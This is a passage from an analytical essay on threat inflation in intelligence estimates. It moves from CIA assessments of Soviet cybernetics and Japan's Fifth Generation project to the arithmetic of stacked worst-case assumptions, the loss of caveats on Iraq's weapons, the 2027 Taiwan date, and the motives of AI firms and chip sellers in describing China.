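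The analysts concluded that Soviet and American research was "about on a par". Soviet work on search, pattern recognition and machine learning compared well with American work, while research on planning was at a very early stage in both countries. For self-organizing systems, meaning machines that improve their own programs, the analysts compared papers from a 1961 symposium in Kiev with papers from a 1959 American conference and found the topics and level of achievement very similar. They therefore put the Soviets two to three years behind in that area as of 1961, according to the text that the CIA released in 2018.

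The analysts also explained that such comparisons were unreliable because AI researchers belonged to competing schools with no common standard of success. An American expert who found no Soviet work on a favourite method would rate the Soviets lower, while a critic of that method would credit them for avoiding a dead end.

One experiment the analysts described supports their judgement that Soviet theory was good. Mark Ayzerman, at an institute in Moscow, was teaching a computer to recognise handwritten digits. The program treated each image as a point in a mathematical space. Each training example had an influence that weakened with distance from its point, and the program assigned a new image to the digit whose examples had the strongest influence there. Ayzerman trained it on ten samples of each of five digits, and it correctly identified all 150 further samples of each. With all ten digits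 it was right 85 percent of the time. The analysts noted that an American device for identifying sonar contacts used a very similar method. Ayzerman's idea later became one of the foundations of kernel methods, a family of machine-learning techniques that became standard in the 1990s.

The report's forecasts were weaker than its comparison. The analysts expected Soviet research to advance at least as fast as Western research, and thought Soviet engineers could probably build the equipment once the theories had become designs. They attributed the apparently faster Soviet progress to official support, and inferred the regime's commitment partly from scientists' unusual freedom to discuss the subject in print. Soviet factories could not make good computers in large numbers, and neither the official support nor the open discussion showed that they could.

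### A network on paper

Other CIA reports of the time dealt with the planned national computer network. In February 1964 the agency sent about a hundred people in the Defense Department, the State Department and other parts of the government a secret report that mentioned the network. The table compares claims from three CIA reports with what Gerovitch found.

| CIA report | What analysts reported | What existed |
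|---|---|---|
| February 1964 | Architects and engineers were drawing up plans for the system's headquarters in Moscow, on a site already selected | The institute that was to design the system had a few crowded rooms and no computer. Its building was not ready until the mid-1970s |
| January 1965 | Computer centres would be linked region by region by 1967 | The institute received its first computer in 1967 and put it in a local high school. Its first network consisted of two machines |
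| October 1966 | 350 computer centres "might become nodes" in the network | Most centres had a single machine and no link to any other. Lithuania had nine computers in 1968 |

The 1965 forecast was wrong. The 1964 claim may have been literally true, since planners can choose a site long before anyone builds on it, but the choice of a site was poor evidence that a working system was near.

The 1966 claim was more cautious than Gerovitch suggests in saying that the analysts "wildly overestimated" the threat. It comes from the CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966), which also says the Soviets were "still at an early stage" of developing the network. The report blames Soviet weaknesses in computing on poor production technology and predicts that the country's best new machine, the BESM-6, will take some years to become widely available. But it also lists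 the network among systems "known to be under construction".

The analysts' figures may also have overstated how fast the programme was growing. Their count of computer centres rose from 240 to 350 in a year, but a footnote explains that the additional 110 were "built or identified" in 1965, so some may have been older centres they had only just noticed. The analysts also reported that six new cybernetics institutes had roughly doubled the number of such institutes, but they noted that the ones in Yerevan and Baku were existing computer centres that the authorities had reorganised. Institutions have good reason to adopt an official label that brings prestige, so counting the institutions that use it exaggerates how much the work has grown.

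In *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters describes many Soviet attempts to build a national computer network between 1959 and 1989, all of which failed. The American ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, went online in 1969.

### Enthusiasts and ministries

Gerovitch writes that CIA analysts "apparently confused" the enthusiasm of Soviet cyberneticians with government policy. The enthusiasts wrote books, gave interviews and predicted a computerised economy. The officials who would have had to carry out the plan were sceptical, partly because automated planning threatened their power, and they reviewed and reorganised the reform until it stopped. Kurek adds in *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union* that the economic ministries each built separate computer systems to protect their positions.

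The diagnosis fits the evidence, but the mistake was easier to make than it sounds, because the party programme was official policy, at least on paper, and some leading enthusiasts held high office. Aksel Berg, who chaired the cybernetics council, was an engineer admiral. Viktor Glushkov, the head of the cybernetics institute in Kiev, also chaired a government council for bringing computers into the economy. Analysts who read Berg or Glushkov were reading Soviet officials, but neither man could make the ministries spend money or share their data.

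A better check would have been to look for budgets, deliveries of computers and orders that ministries had obeyed, though some of this was hard to obtain from abroad. But the CIA's analysts knew by 1966 that Soviet computer production was weak, which was a reason to doubt that the Soviets could equip a network of several thousand centres. Readers of Chinese military journals today have the same difficulty telling an author's hopes from a funded programme.

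The Soviet Ministry of Defence did have money for computing, and in the mid-1960s it was building its own network. The cybernetic economists asked it to let civilians share the system. The ministry replied that it received all the money it asked for while the economists got nothing, and that "if we cooperate, neither of us will get any money." An analyst who had recognised the enthusiasts' exaggeration and concluded that there was no real Soviet computing effort would have missed the military programme.

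### Did the scare help American AI?

The scare coincided with a large increase in American spending on AI. From 1963 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, funded Project MAC at MIT and other work so generously that Marvin Minsky, who benefited from the money, called it "heaven". Gerovitch argues that the scare focused American science administrators on how people and computers could work together.

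The evidence for that effect is thin. Gerovitch shows that the money arrived at the right time, and that J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the ARPA office responsible, was close to Wiesner, the science adviser, and to two members of the panel. But Licklider had published his plan for networks of shared, interactive computers in 1960, before the party congress and the CIA's briefings. Gerovitch cites no official who approved the money because of Soviet cybernetics, and Wiesner did not believe in the threat. The scare also did some harm by associating the word "cybernetics" with communism and making federal money harder to get for research under that name.

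### Japan's Fifth Generation

The next alarm had a firmer basis because the Japanese government had published a plan and funded it. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that would reason from large stores of knowledge, use many processors at once and eventually converse in ordinary language.

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans about Japan's Fifth Generation computer project in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that knowledge was becoming the main source of national wealth and that Japan could dominate the computer industry. They thought the project was unlikely to succeed completely within ten years, but feared that partial success would be enough. They proposed a national centre for the new technology in the United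 States. Feigenbaum had co-founded companies that sold AI software, so he stood to gain from the proposal, but he also knew the field better than almost anyone.

In October 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the Strategic Computing Initiative. The agency planned to develop a driverless army vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle, and it spent about a billion dollars on the initiative over the next decade. DARPA's managers cited Japan when they asked Congress for money, but they also had other reasons for wanting a bigger computing programme, so it is hard to say how much citing Japan increased their funding.

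Neither programme produced the intelligent machines its planners had described. Japan spent roughly 400 million dollars by 1992 and built working parallel computers, but few companies wanted them because cheaper general-purpose machines had become so fast. The ministry eventually offered the software free to anyone. DARPA's vehicle could follow a road at about 20 kilometres an hour by 1987, far short of what scouting a battlefield required. But the initiative helped pay for early parallel supercomputers and progress in speech recognition. Related DARPA work on planning produced DART, a scheduling program that American forces used to move troops and equipment during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91.

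American alarmists overrated the Soviet plan because they mistook a proposal for a commitment. Japan did commit to its project, but the technology fell short of everyone's expectations, including Japan's own. Checking whether the rival had funded the project would have corrected the first error but not the second, which required judging whether the method could work.

Japan is also a poor stand-in for the Soviet Union or China. It was an American ally, its project was civilian, and its researchers published their results and welcomed foreign visitors. The Americans who worried about it were mostly concerned about markets. Their mistakes are therefore some evidence about forecasting AI, but very little about how intelligence agencies judge a hostile and secretive military.

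Both alarms also concerned machines that nobody yet knew how to build. Much of what the PLA now wants is already on sale, so the failures of the 1960s and 1980s are weak grounds for expecting the Chinese effort to fail in the same way.

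## How do worst-case assumptions raise an estimate?

An analyst who makes a worst-case assumption fills a gap in the evidence with the most dangerous value they think possible. One openly labelled assumption does little harm, but multiplying several together can raise an estimate far above what the evidence supports. The same can happen when someone reports the earliest possible date as the expected one, treats what a rival could do as what it will do, or repeats a worst-case figure without its caveat.

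### Multiplying cautious guesses

Suppose an analyst wants to know how many AI-guided drones a rival has built. The analyst multiplies five numbers: factories, production lines per factory, workers per line, drones per worker per month, and months of production. The best estimates are 4, 5, 20, 1 and 10, which give 4,000 drones.

All five numbers are uncertain. We assume each follows a log-normal distribution, which is commonly used for a quantity that cannot fall below zero and that the analyst knows only to within a ratio. The best estimate is the median, so the true value is equally likely to be above or below it. The true value is also as likely to be less than half the median as more than double it. The standard deviation is 0.5 in natural logarithms, which gives the true value about a two-in-three chance of lying between 0.6 and 1.65 times the median.

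To be cautious, the analyst now replaces each number with its 90th percentile, which the true value has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. On a bell curve, the 90th percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations above the median. With a standard deviation of 0.5 on the natural-log scale, the increase is 0.64, which multiplies each input by about 1.9. The 20 workers become 38, which would not seem outrageous. But multiplying five factors of 1.9 gives about 25, so the estimate rises from 4,000 drones to nearly 100,000.

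Although every input was a 90th-percentile estimate, the result is far more extreme than that. If the five guesses are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so the errors will partly cancel. To find the spread of the total, we add the squares of the standard deviations (five times 0.25, or 1.25) and take the square root, which is about 1.12. The total's 90th percentile is therefore 1.28 times 1.12, or 1.43, above the median in logarithms, which is about 4.2 times the median, or 17,000 drones. The analyst's figure is 3.2 above the median in logarithms. That is nearly 2.9 standard deviations, which puts it near the 99.8th percentile, so the true number would exceed it in about one case in 500.

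Multiplying the 90th-percentile values of n factors gives e^(0.64n) times the median, while the true 90th percentile of the product is e^(0.64√n) times the median, so the gap widens quickly as factors are added.

| Number of factors | Every factor at its 90th percentile | True 90th percentile of the total | Percentile of the stacked figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 times the median | 1.9 times | 90th |
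| 2 | 3.6 times | 2.5 times | 96.5th |
| 3 | 6.8 times | 3.0 times | 98.7th |
| 5 | 25 times | 4.2 times | 99.8th |

The effect disappears if the factors are perfectly correlated, because their errors no longer cancel and 25 times the median is the true 90th percentile. Real programmes fall between independence and perfect correlation, since a surge in funding can add factories, lines and workers at once. If every pair of factors has a correlation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the true 90th percentile is about 12 times the median, and the stacked figure falls near the 95th. Anyone who stacks cautious inputs and calls the result a one-in-ten case is assuming perfect correlation, probably without noticing. Estimates of China's spending on military AI involve similar chains of guesses.

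### Five steps to a working system

The same logic applies to dates, except that the low value is now the alarming one. Before a navy can field software that picks out warships in satellite images, it has to gather labelled pictures of ships, acquire chips to train and run the model, integrate the software with its command systems, test it, and train the crews. Suppose these five steps happen in sequence, and each takes a year at the median, with the same spread as before. A cautious analyst uses the 10th-percentile time for each step, a little over six months, and gets a total of 2.6 years. If work starts in January 2027, the analyst warns of a finished system in August 2029.

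The true median for the whole project is about five and a half years, or mid-2032. It is more than five years because a step can finish late by more than it can finish early. The project has a 10 percent chance of finishing within about 4.1 years, or by early 2031, and well under a 1 percent chance of finishing by August 2029.

These figures assume that every step succeeds in the end. If each of five steps has an 80 percent chance of success and the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about one in three. An analyst who reads five separate reports, each judging that one step will probably work, could easily conclude that the system will probably arrive, when it probably won't. If the steps are perfectly correlated because they all depend entirely on whether one general keeps the budget, the whole project has the same 80 percent chance of success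 as each step.

### The earliest date and the expected date

People who have to prepare for a weapon want to know how soon it could arrive. An analyst might answer that it will most likely arrive in 2032 but could come as early as 2029. An aide shortens this to "as early as 2029" in the minister's briefing, and the minister tells parliament that the rival will have the weapon by 2029.

In September 1990, shortly after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which agrees the assessments that go to ministers, distinguished the worst case from what was likely. It said Iraq could "conceivably" have one untested nuclear weapon by the end of the year. To do so, Iraq would have had to divert nuclear material from civil sites, recover unburnt uranium from reactor fuel and already have made progress on the explosives and firing system. The JIC added that the technical difficulties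 were "virtually insurmountable" in the time. The official British *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), known as the Butler Review, quotes the assessment. Iraq later admitted that it had begun such a crash programme in August 1990 and then abandoned it. The JIC was right to mention the danger and to consider it remote, but a reader who remembered only the date would have expected an Iraqi bomb by the end of the year.

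An estimate that gives both an earliest date and a most probable date can still get both wrong. The CIA gave both for the Soviet atomic bomb in July 1949, and the Soviets had the bomb before either date.

### Ready by 2027

The most familiar date in American debate about the PLA is 2027, the centenary of its founding. In 2020, China's leaders made that year a target for military modernisation. The published goal is vague, but it includes faster progress in "mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization", so it covers AI and much else. According to Defense News' *How DC became obsessed with a potential 2027 Chinese invasion of Taiwan* (2024), US officials say that Xi Jinping also told the PLA to be ready to invade Taiwan by then. They have not released the text of the speech they cite, and China has never publicly confirmed the order.

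Forecasting war in 2027 from this order requires assuming that the PLA will meet its target on time and that Xi will attack once it does. If the chance of the first is one in two, and the chance that Xi would then attack within the year is one in ten, the chance of an invasion that year by a ready PLA is one in twenty. The first two numbers are invented, but any plausible pair gives a much smaller chance of invasion than of readiness.

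The 2027 date entered American politics in March 2021, when Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told senators that the threat to Taiwan was "manifest during this decade, in fact, in the next six years". He did not mention an invasion or 2027 in that sentence, but the next day's Inquirer News headline, *Top US commander fears Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2027* (2021), included both.

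Other officials tried to distinguish readiness from intention. William Burns, the CIA director, said in February 2023 that Xi had ordered the PLA to be ready by 2027 but that this did not mean he had decided to invade in that year or any other. General Mark Milley, then America's top military officer, argued the point with a member of Congress who thought earlier witnesses had predicted an invasion by 2027. Defense News reported that people around Washington were phoning a senior defence official to ask whether China would invade that year. General Mike Minihan, the head of the Air Force's transport command, went further in a memo that leaked in early 2023, writing that his gut told him America would fight China in 2025, but no war took place that year.

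The same defence official said the confusion had become less common by 2024, but it had not gone away. In March 2026, three news reports gave different accounts of what was apparently the same Pentagon judgement from 2025. Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) reported that, in the Pentagon's view, China was building up the *capability* to defeat Taiwan and its allies by 2027. AFP's *Intel report* (2026) reported that defence officials had flagged 2027 as a "possible timeline for an attack". The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had projected that Beijing *wanted* to take the island by force as early as 2027.

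The US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment prompted all three. It judged that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. This is consistent with what Burns said in 2023, but Liang (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence*, points out that it contradicts a widespread interpretation of his remarks.

The assumption that the PLA would be ready on time now looks doubtful too. *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times in October, cites unnamed current and former US officials who said that an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely. They said that Xi had not withdrawn the target, but that his purge of the armed forces had delayed preparations and Beijing also wanted to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election. A target is a poor best estimate of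 when the work will finish, because it is often closer to the earliest date that the leadership thinks achievable.

Some Americans think the calmer view is mistaken. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the agencies understated China's strategy against Taiwan. Milley himself cautioned that intent can change quickly, and a PLA that can invade is more dangerous than one that cannot. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who now holds Davidson's old command, expressed a similar view in December 2026. Altman (2026), in *China’s Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing*, reports that Paparo avoids treating 2027 as a "go by date" but thinks China's confidence is growing. These are good reasons to watch the PLA's capabilities, and they do not depend on an invasion date.

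The 2027 date also serves legitimately as a hedge. In October 2026 General Ronald Clark, the commander of the US Army in the Pacific, said that his forces were still working towards 2027. *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026) makes clear that he meant a deadline for American preparedness and was not forecasting a war. But a plan that organises years of work can start to look like a prediction. The Stimson Center (2025) compares Taiwan to the Fulda Gap, the corridor in Germany through which American planners expected the Soviet army to attack, and describes Washington's prevailing view of an invasion as threat inflation.

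### How Iraq's weapons lost their caveats

Butler's committee read several hundred JIC assessments of Iraq, going back to 1990, and the secret reports they were based on, so it could follow particular numbers from one paper to the next.

Before the Gulf War of 1991, military commanders needed to know how much chemical agent Iraq might use against them. The JIC briefly adopted a range of 15,000 to 22,000 tonnes on the basis of a single report, then cut it to between 6,000 and 10,000. To get the lower range, analysts estimated that Iraq's plants could make 3,000 to 5,000 tonnes a year and assumed two years of production at full capacity. Iraq later declared that it had made only 3,859 tonnes in total, put 3,315 tonnes of this into weapons, and used about 80 percent of those weapons in its war with Iran. If so, it had no more than about 1,200 tonnes left, and the JIC's lower range was still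 five to eight times too high. However, UN inspectors could not fully verify the declaration, and Iraq had a record of deceiving them. The JIC also did not assume the worst on every point, since its analysts assumed that no stocks remained from the war with Iran.

The Committee of Privy Counsellors thought the method understandable and noted that the JIC had stated its assumptions. But after May 1991 the JIC stopped saying that such figures were worst cases. Anyone who then compared Iraq's declarations with them would have found a shortfall even if the declarations were truthful, and Iraq's real deceptions made the shortfall look like proof of hidden weapons.

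The JIC's assessment of Iraq's missiles also became more certain within a month. In September 1990 the JIC had put Iraq's stock at about 700, and Iraq fired fewer than 100 during the war. On 17 April 1991 the JIC wrote that Iraq "may have up to 600 left (but probably less)". On 9 May it was "confident" that Iraq had substantially under-reported its missiles. The JIC acknowledged in both papers that these were worst-case assessments made without direct intelligence, but this did not make its conclusion more cautious. By January 1992 it thought that Iraq was hiding around 100 Scud-B missiles. In 1997 UN inspectors concluded that they could account for all but two of the Scuds that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union, though that count excluded some missiles built in Iraq.

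On this evidence Butler's committee warned of a risk that worst-case estimates, "shorn of their caveats", would become the "prevailing wisdom". That warning falls short of proving cause and effect, and some of the evidence points the other way. In August 1995 the JIC thought it unlikely that Iraq had a hidden chemical stockpile of any significant size. Its suspicions grew again after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that month and Iraq admitted to more than it had declared. The old tonnage therefore did not simply pass from paper to paper until 2002, but the readiness to treat every gap in Iraq's accounts as a sign of concealment lasted.

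Assessments of plague as a weapon show how changing one word of a caveat can raise an estimate. In March 2002 the JIC judged that Iraq "possibly" had plague, mainly on the basis of reports from around 1990. That August the Defence Intelligence Staff, a separate group of analysts in the Ministry of Defence, wrote that plague was "probably available" to Iraq, and repeated this in March 2003. Butler's committee found no intelligence to support "probably". It was told in explanation that nothing new had categorically ruled out the earlier reports. Nobody has found evidence since the war that Iraq had plague weapons.

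More caveats disappeared in September 2002, when the government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. The officials who drafted it took care that no single statement went beyond the JIC's judgements, but they left out the JIC's warnings about how little intelligence lay behind some of them. Tony Blair, the prime minister, then told parliament that the intelligence picture was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". The public, unlike ministers, had not seen the warnings in the original papers. The process did keep out one claim, that plague was a current threat, because the JIC thought the intelligence too weak.

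Butler's committee found no evidence that senior officials had pulled JIC assessments towards their departments' policies. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), commenting on the British and American inquiries, thought it crucial to examine the roles of the White House and Downing Street too. The loss of caveats was avoidable, whatever part politics played. The JIC's nuclear assessments of the same country impressed Butler's committee, partly because they stated openly where earlier ones had been wrong and why.

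### Assuming that every obstacle will hold

Even the nuclear assessments began with a serious underestimate. In September 1990 the JIC thought that Iraq, without significant foreign help, would need at least three years to start producing fissile material, the explosive core of a bomb, and another year to have enough for one device. It assumed that Iraq was enriching uranium only with centrifuges. After the war, it learned that Iraq had investigated four methods and had made the most progress with one that separates uranium atoms with magnets. In October 1991 the JIC concluded that, without the war, Iraq could have built its first weapon by 1993. Under the 1990 estimate, the earliest date was late 1994.

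The JIC's mistake was to treat an obstacle on one route as an obstacle to the whole project. Suppose a rival has four independent ways to solve a problem, each with a 20 percent chance of working by a certain date. The chance that all four fail is 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 41 percent, so the rival has about a 59 percent chance of success. An analyst who knows about only one route will estimate 20 percent. A shared weakness, such as a lack of engineers, would lower the rival's actual chance of success, but not below 20 percent.

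A Chinese developer that cannot buy the best American chips might use Chinese ones, rent computing power abroad, or settle for a smaller model. Engineers might also collect data while they wait for chips, in which case an analyst who adds the two delays together will predict too late a date.

Pessimistic assumptions about a rival's chances compound across steps, just as cautious ones do. In the earlier timetable, an analyst who gives each of the five steps a duration it has only a one-in-ten chance of exceeding gets a total of nine and a half years, although the whole project has only a one-in-ten chance of taking longer than about seven and a half. If the true chance of success at each step is 80 percent and the analyst puts it at 60, the estimated chance for the whole project falls from about 33 percent to 8. An error of only 20 points at each step could therefore lead a minister to ignore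 a one-in-three danger.

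## Who gains from a high estimate, and does it change the numbers?

Many assumptions in an estimate are matters of judgement, and some people who make or quote estimates benefit when the figure is high, while others benefit when it is low. It is usually easy to see who benefits, but much harder to show that this changed the figure.

### What analysts have to fear

A common explanation for alarming estimates is that governments blame analysts more for a missed danger than for a false alarm. Suppose an analyst must either warn of a weapon or keep quiet, and expects a miss to do nine times as much damage to their career as a false alarm. If p is the chance that the weapon exists, and the damage from a false alarm counts as 1, the expected damage is 9p from keeping quiet and 1 − p from warning. Warning is safer for the analyst whenever p is above one in ten. If a miss does k times as much damage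 as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + k).

This analyst will raise many false alarms without holding any mistaken beliefs. The analyst is being honest if the warning gives the chance as one in ten, but is inflating the threat if the warning leaves readers thinking that the weapon probably exists.

The ratio of nine is invented, and the real one probably depends on the most recent scandal. After the Iraq war, official inquiries in Washington and London criticised analysts for raising a false alarm. The Canadian analysts whom Mandel and Barnes studied were underconfident in both directions, which we would not expect if they feared only misses.

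### Budgets, elections and airtime

Armed services compete for money, and a rival's programme helps to justify their own. *China Threat Inflation and America's Nonsensical Plans* (Grazier, 2022), a paper for the Project On Government Oversight, which investigates government waste, quotes Admiral Chris Grady's response to a 2020 report about China's newest aircraft carrier. Grady, who commanded US Fleet Forces, said "Good on 'em. It makes the argument that carriers are important." He was open about the Chinese carrier helping the US Navy's case for its own, but the remark does not show that he exaggerated what the ship could do.

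Grazier lists others who gain. The hundred largest defence contractors earned nearly 8 percent more in 2021 than in 2020. Retired officers take jobs with defence firms and appear on television. The US government and the defence industry gave over a billion dollars in six years to the fifty think tanks they funded most. Experts from these think tanks rarely mention this money when they go on air to call for more spending. Press reports mentioned the "Chinese military" 57 percent more often in 2020 than in 2019.

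These figures show that there is a market for alarming estimates, but they are weak evidence that the market produces the estimates. The press had good reason to write more about the PLA in 2020, when Chinese troops killed Indian soldiers in a border clash. Grazier also cites two veteran critics of the Pentagon, Chuck Spinney and Pierre Sprey, who compared defence budgets since the Korean War with a line rising 5 percent a year. In their account, whenever spending fell below the line, a foreign threat appeared and pushed it back up. One of those threats was the attack of 11 September 2001, which the Pentagon did not invent. Most decades also have enough foreign dangers for a critic to find one near any dip in the budget.

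Politicians want defence jobs in their states and an enemy that voters recognise, and Michael Swaine, a China specialist, counts both among the causes of threat inflation in his Quincy Institute paper on the subject. He warns in a footnote, however, that local defence jobs do not dictate what politicians believe. One of his examples is a claim with weak support, whatever the motive behind it. In September 2020 a task force of the House Armed Services Committee reported a "consensus among national security experts" that China could overtake the United States militarily in as few as five years, citing only a magazine article.

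### What AI companies asked for

AI companies have cited China when asking the US government for both lighter regulation and money. In March 2025 OpenAI sent proposals to the White House office drafting a national AI plan. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that the American lead was "not wide" and "narrowing". He asked for relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had proposed that year, arguing that such laws helped China because they were easier to enforce against American firms than Chinese ones. He also urged the government to adopt advanced AI faster, which OpenAI sells, and cited China's "ambitious targets" for using it in its administration, security services and armed forces. Targets are the weakest stage of evidence about a military programme.

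Just Security found that companies, universities and think tanks made several of the same requests in their submissions, including a federal override of state AI laws and export controls. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* points out that OpenAI and Meta used the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, to justify policies they had sought before DeepSeek was well known. OpenAI, for instance, wanted a ruling that training on copyrighted text is fair use, and wrote that without it "the race for AI is effectively over". The requests came first, so DeepSeek did not prompt them, but this does not show that OpenAI misdescribed DeepSeek. Lehane's filing in fact said that DeepSeek's best-known model was at most on a par with several American ones.

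In October 2025 the company asked for public money. Lehane (2025) warned of an "electron gap", because China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. He proposed wider tax credits for AI data centres and their suppliers, along with grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers. The gap is real, but the comparison somewhat overstates China's advantage, because most of the new Chinese capacity was solar and wind, which on average generate well below their rated power. The figures also don't show how much of the electricity goes to AI, let alone to the PLA.

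OpenAI had an interest in warning that the lead was narrowing, and the warning has proved correct. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, describes cheaper Chinese open-weight models reducing the commercial advantage of the big American laboratories. But OpenAI's warning was about commercial models, and the quality of a Chinese chatbot is weak evidence of the PLA's ability to find ships.

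The companies' interests have also shifted. By December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for limits on AI development. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes two Axios journalists who took this as a sign that the companies feared losing control of their creations, and adds that they may just want rules that keep out competitors. Politicians still cited China as a reason not to halt development. Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) reports that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said in September that a moratorium would make America lose its edge. The article, published in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, also quotes Chinese experts who think that both American camps want to contain China, a conclusion that suits Beijing.

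Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers use a "purported" arms race with China to get military AI into service without the safety standards that engineers apply to nuclear plants and weapons. They add that this could leave American forces with unreliable systems that an enemy could exploit. Their argument concerns the effects of claiming there is a race, so it would still matter if China were advancing as fast as the companies say.

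### Chip sellers, export controls and Beijing

A company that wants to sell chips to China has the opposite incentive, because it has to persuade Washington that the sales will not strengthen the PLA. In January 2026 Nvidia said that China had "more than enough domestic chips" for all its military uses, and millions left over. The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (2026) reports the statement, which answered a charge by John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China. Moolenaar accepted that there was no public sign that DeepSeek was a military contractor when Nvidia gave it technical help.

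Sixteen days before Moolenaar's letter, Members of Congress (2026) had written to the commerce secretary to oppose the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. They said that China could not make the advanced chips its AI industry needed, partly because of export controls. Defenders of the controls have a reason to say this, since it would show that the controls work.

The two claims could both be true, because Nvidia was talking about the PLA's needs and the lawmakers about a whole industry's, and an army might use only a small fraction of a country's chips. To check them, we would need to know how many advanced chips China makes and how many the PLA uses. Smuggling is better evidence than either statement. On 3 December 2026 senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips smuggled into China, and Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of boosting profits by putting national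 security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If Chinese buyers go to smugglers for American chips, the domestic supply probably doesn't meet everyone's needs, though the buyers may well be civilian.

Defenders of export controls also have conflicting interests. They need China to be short of chips to show that the controls are working, but they also need its military AI to be advancing to show that the controls are urgent. An official can make both arguments in one speech, so hawks do not always want the higher estimate.

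The Chinese government has reasons both to hide its strength and to display it. Peters and Beaver (2024), in *The Defense Department's China Military Power Report*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, say that Beijing leaves large sums out of its official defence budget to conceal its build-up. Grazier suggests that Beijing may be showing off new weapons to goad America into ruinous spending. This is speculation, since he infers the purpose from the effect, and a government may display a missile simply to deter an attack. Whatever its purpose, a rival's publicity is poor evidence of strength, since Khrushchev's boasts misled the CIA in 1959.

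### Swaine and Heritage on the Pentagon's reports

The Pentagon's annual report to Congress on the Chinese military is the fullest official American account of the PLA, and critics attack it from both sides. Swaine finds the reports usually balanced but objects to some of their language. The 2020 report said that China had "the largest navy in the world" and referred to "staggering amounts of new military hardware", and the 2021 report said that China's air force was "rapidly catching up" with Western air forces.

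Swaine found worse examples elsewhere. In March 2022 the head of US Strategic Command told senators that China could escalate a conflict to any level of violence, "in any domain, worldwide". Swaine says this is true of nuclear and cyber weapons but nowhere near true of conventional forces. A congressional commission wrote that China "plans" to threaten or use its missiles against its neighbours and American bases, and Swaine says the commission's only evidence was that the missiles could reach them. He also thinks official sources often fail to weigh the PLA's weaknesses properly, including poor officer training, weak anti-submarine forces and no combat experience of joint operations. A former US government analyst told him that new equipment was in many cases arriving faster than the PLA could train crews to use it.

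Swaine gives psychological and cultural causes as well as financial ones. Research suggests that people detect too many threats, and that experts overestimate the chance of war because they can easily imagine how it would start. Americans and Chinese distrust each other's political systems. American leaders have long relied on foreign dangers to unite the country, and the press seeks comment from former officials who believe in American primacy. Swaine admits that these general tendencies cannot prove that any particular assessment of the PLA is inflated.

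Writing about the 2023 report, Peters and Beaver think the Pentagon "almost certainly underestimates" the threat. They do not mention Swaine but cover much of the same ground. So does Brookings' *Does the Pentagon report on China's military correctly judge the threat?* (2022), which says it is reasonable to call China the Pentagon's "pacing challenge" but that Americans tend to overhype the danger.

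| Subject in the Pentagon's reports | Case that it overstates the threat | Case that it understates the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Navy, the world's largest by number of ships | American ships weigh about twice as much in total (Brookings) | China is still adding carriers, destroyers and long-range missiles (Peters and Beaver) |
| Air force | Pilots still lag in skill and experience (Swaine) | It is on course to be the world's largest (Peters and Beaver) |
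| Defence budget | It is no more than about 2 percent of China's economy (Swaine, Brookings) | The official figure leaves out large items, and money goes further in China (Peters and Beaver) |
| Nuclear warheads | The 1,000 to 1,500 forecast for about 2035 would be 20 to 30 percent of the American total (Brookings) | China will match the American arsenal by 2032 (Peters and Beaver) |

Nobody disputes the number of ships. Grazier gives 355 Chinese ships against 292 American ones, a lead of about 22 percent, and calls the Chinese fleet "significantly larger" by that measure. Swaine calls the lead slight. Both think the threat is inflated, so how a writer describes the lead is a poor guide to bias. The right comparison depends on where the war is fought. Total tonnage matters more on distant oceans, but a war over Taiwan would be fought near China's coast, where Swaine accepts that China has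 at least rough parity.

The two sides disagree less about the budget than they appear to. Peters and Beaver cite estimates that real spending is at least 30 to 40 percent above the official 230 billion dollars. That makes roughly 300 to 320 billion, still under 2 percent of an economy worth about 18 trillion. Swaine's percentage would be wrong only if spending were much higher, as in the 700 billion estimate that Peters and Beaver also mention. Their point about prices is stronger. Chinese military personnel earn about a quarter as much as Americans, so a modest share of China's economy can pay for a very large force.

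The Heritage forecast for warheads looks too high. Peters and Beaver say that China built 100 warheads in a year, which would have brought its stock to about 500. At that rate, it would have about 1,400 in 2032. Swaine cites about 3,800 American warheads, roughly 1,750 of them deployed. China would have to build faster to match even the deployed warheads by 2032, and the Pentagon has since reported that production slowed in 2024.

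None of these passages is about AI, where there are far fewer agreed numbers and the choice of adjective matters more.

### How to tell whether a motive moved a number

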